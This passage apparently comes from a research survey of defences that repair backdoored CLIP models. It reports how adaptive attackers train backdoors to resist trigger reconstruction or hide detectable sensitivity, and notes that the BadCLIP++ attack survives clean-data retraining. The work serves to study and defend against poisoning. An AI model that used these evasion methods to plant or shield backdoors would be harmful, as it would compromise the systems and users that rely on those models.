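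All four repairs were developed against triggers in images. They don't cover backdoors in the text encoder or targeted poisoning, which has no trigger to reconstruct and only one photograph to correct. Most of the models tested were OpenAI checkpoints that researchers had backdoored by fine-tuning. CleanCLIP's main tests used models poisoned from the start of training, but these were small and inaccurate. Singh and colleagues tried PAR on one such model, trained on a million pairs, and completely removed its blended-noise trigger, but the model's clean accuracy was about 6%.

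### Attacks that anticipate the repair

Some of the teams also tested their defences against attackers who knew the method. In InverTune's test, the attacker trained the backdoor to resist reconstruction. The reconstructed trigger then worked only 63.5% of the time, but the last step still cut the real trigger's success rate from 99.3% to 0.01%. Singh and colleagues planted a new backdoor in a model that PAR had already repaired, to see whether a second repair would push it back towards the first backdoor. The second repair cut the success rate from 98.0% to 0.1%, but after two rounds clean accuracy had fallen from 58.6% to 48.2%.

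GARD was tested against two such attackers. One regularly simulated the repair during the attack and trained the backdoor to survive it, and the other trained the model to hide the sensitivity that GARD detects. Neither kept a success rate above 0.8%. However, the first attacker's simulation applied only two repair updates to a copy of the model, while the real repair takes about 3,100, so a backdoor that survived the simulation might not survive the full repair.

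The published tests of PAR, InverTune and GARD don't include BadCLIP++, a 2026 attack designed to survive training on clean data. Even its data-only version largely survived CleanCLIP. GARD might do better, because BadCLIP++ uses a small patch whose position varies, and GARD doesn't need to know where the patch will appear. But GARD finds directions in which the model is unusually sensitive, and BadCLIP++ places triggered images close to real images of the target, where the backdoor is hardest to distinguish from the ordinary class.
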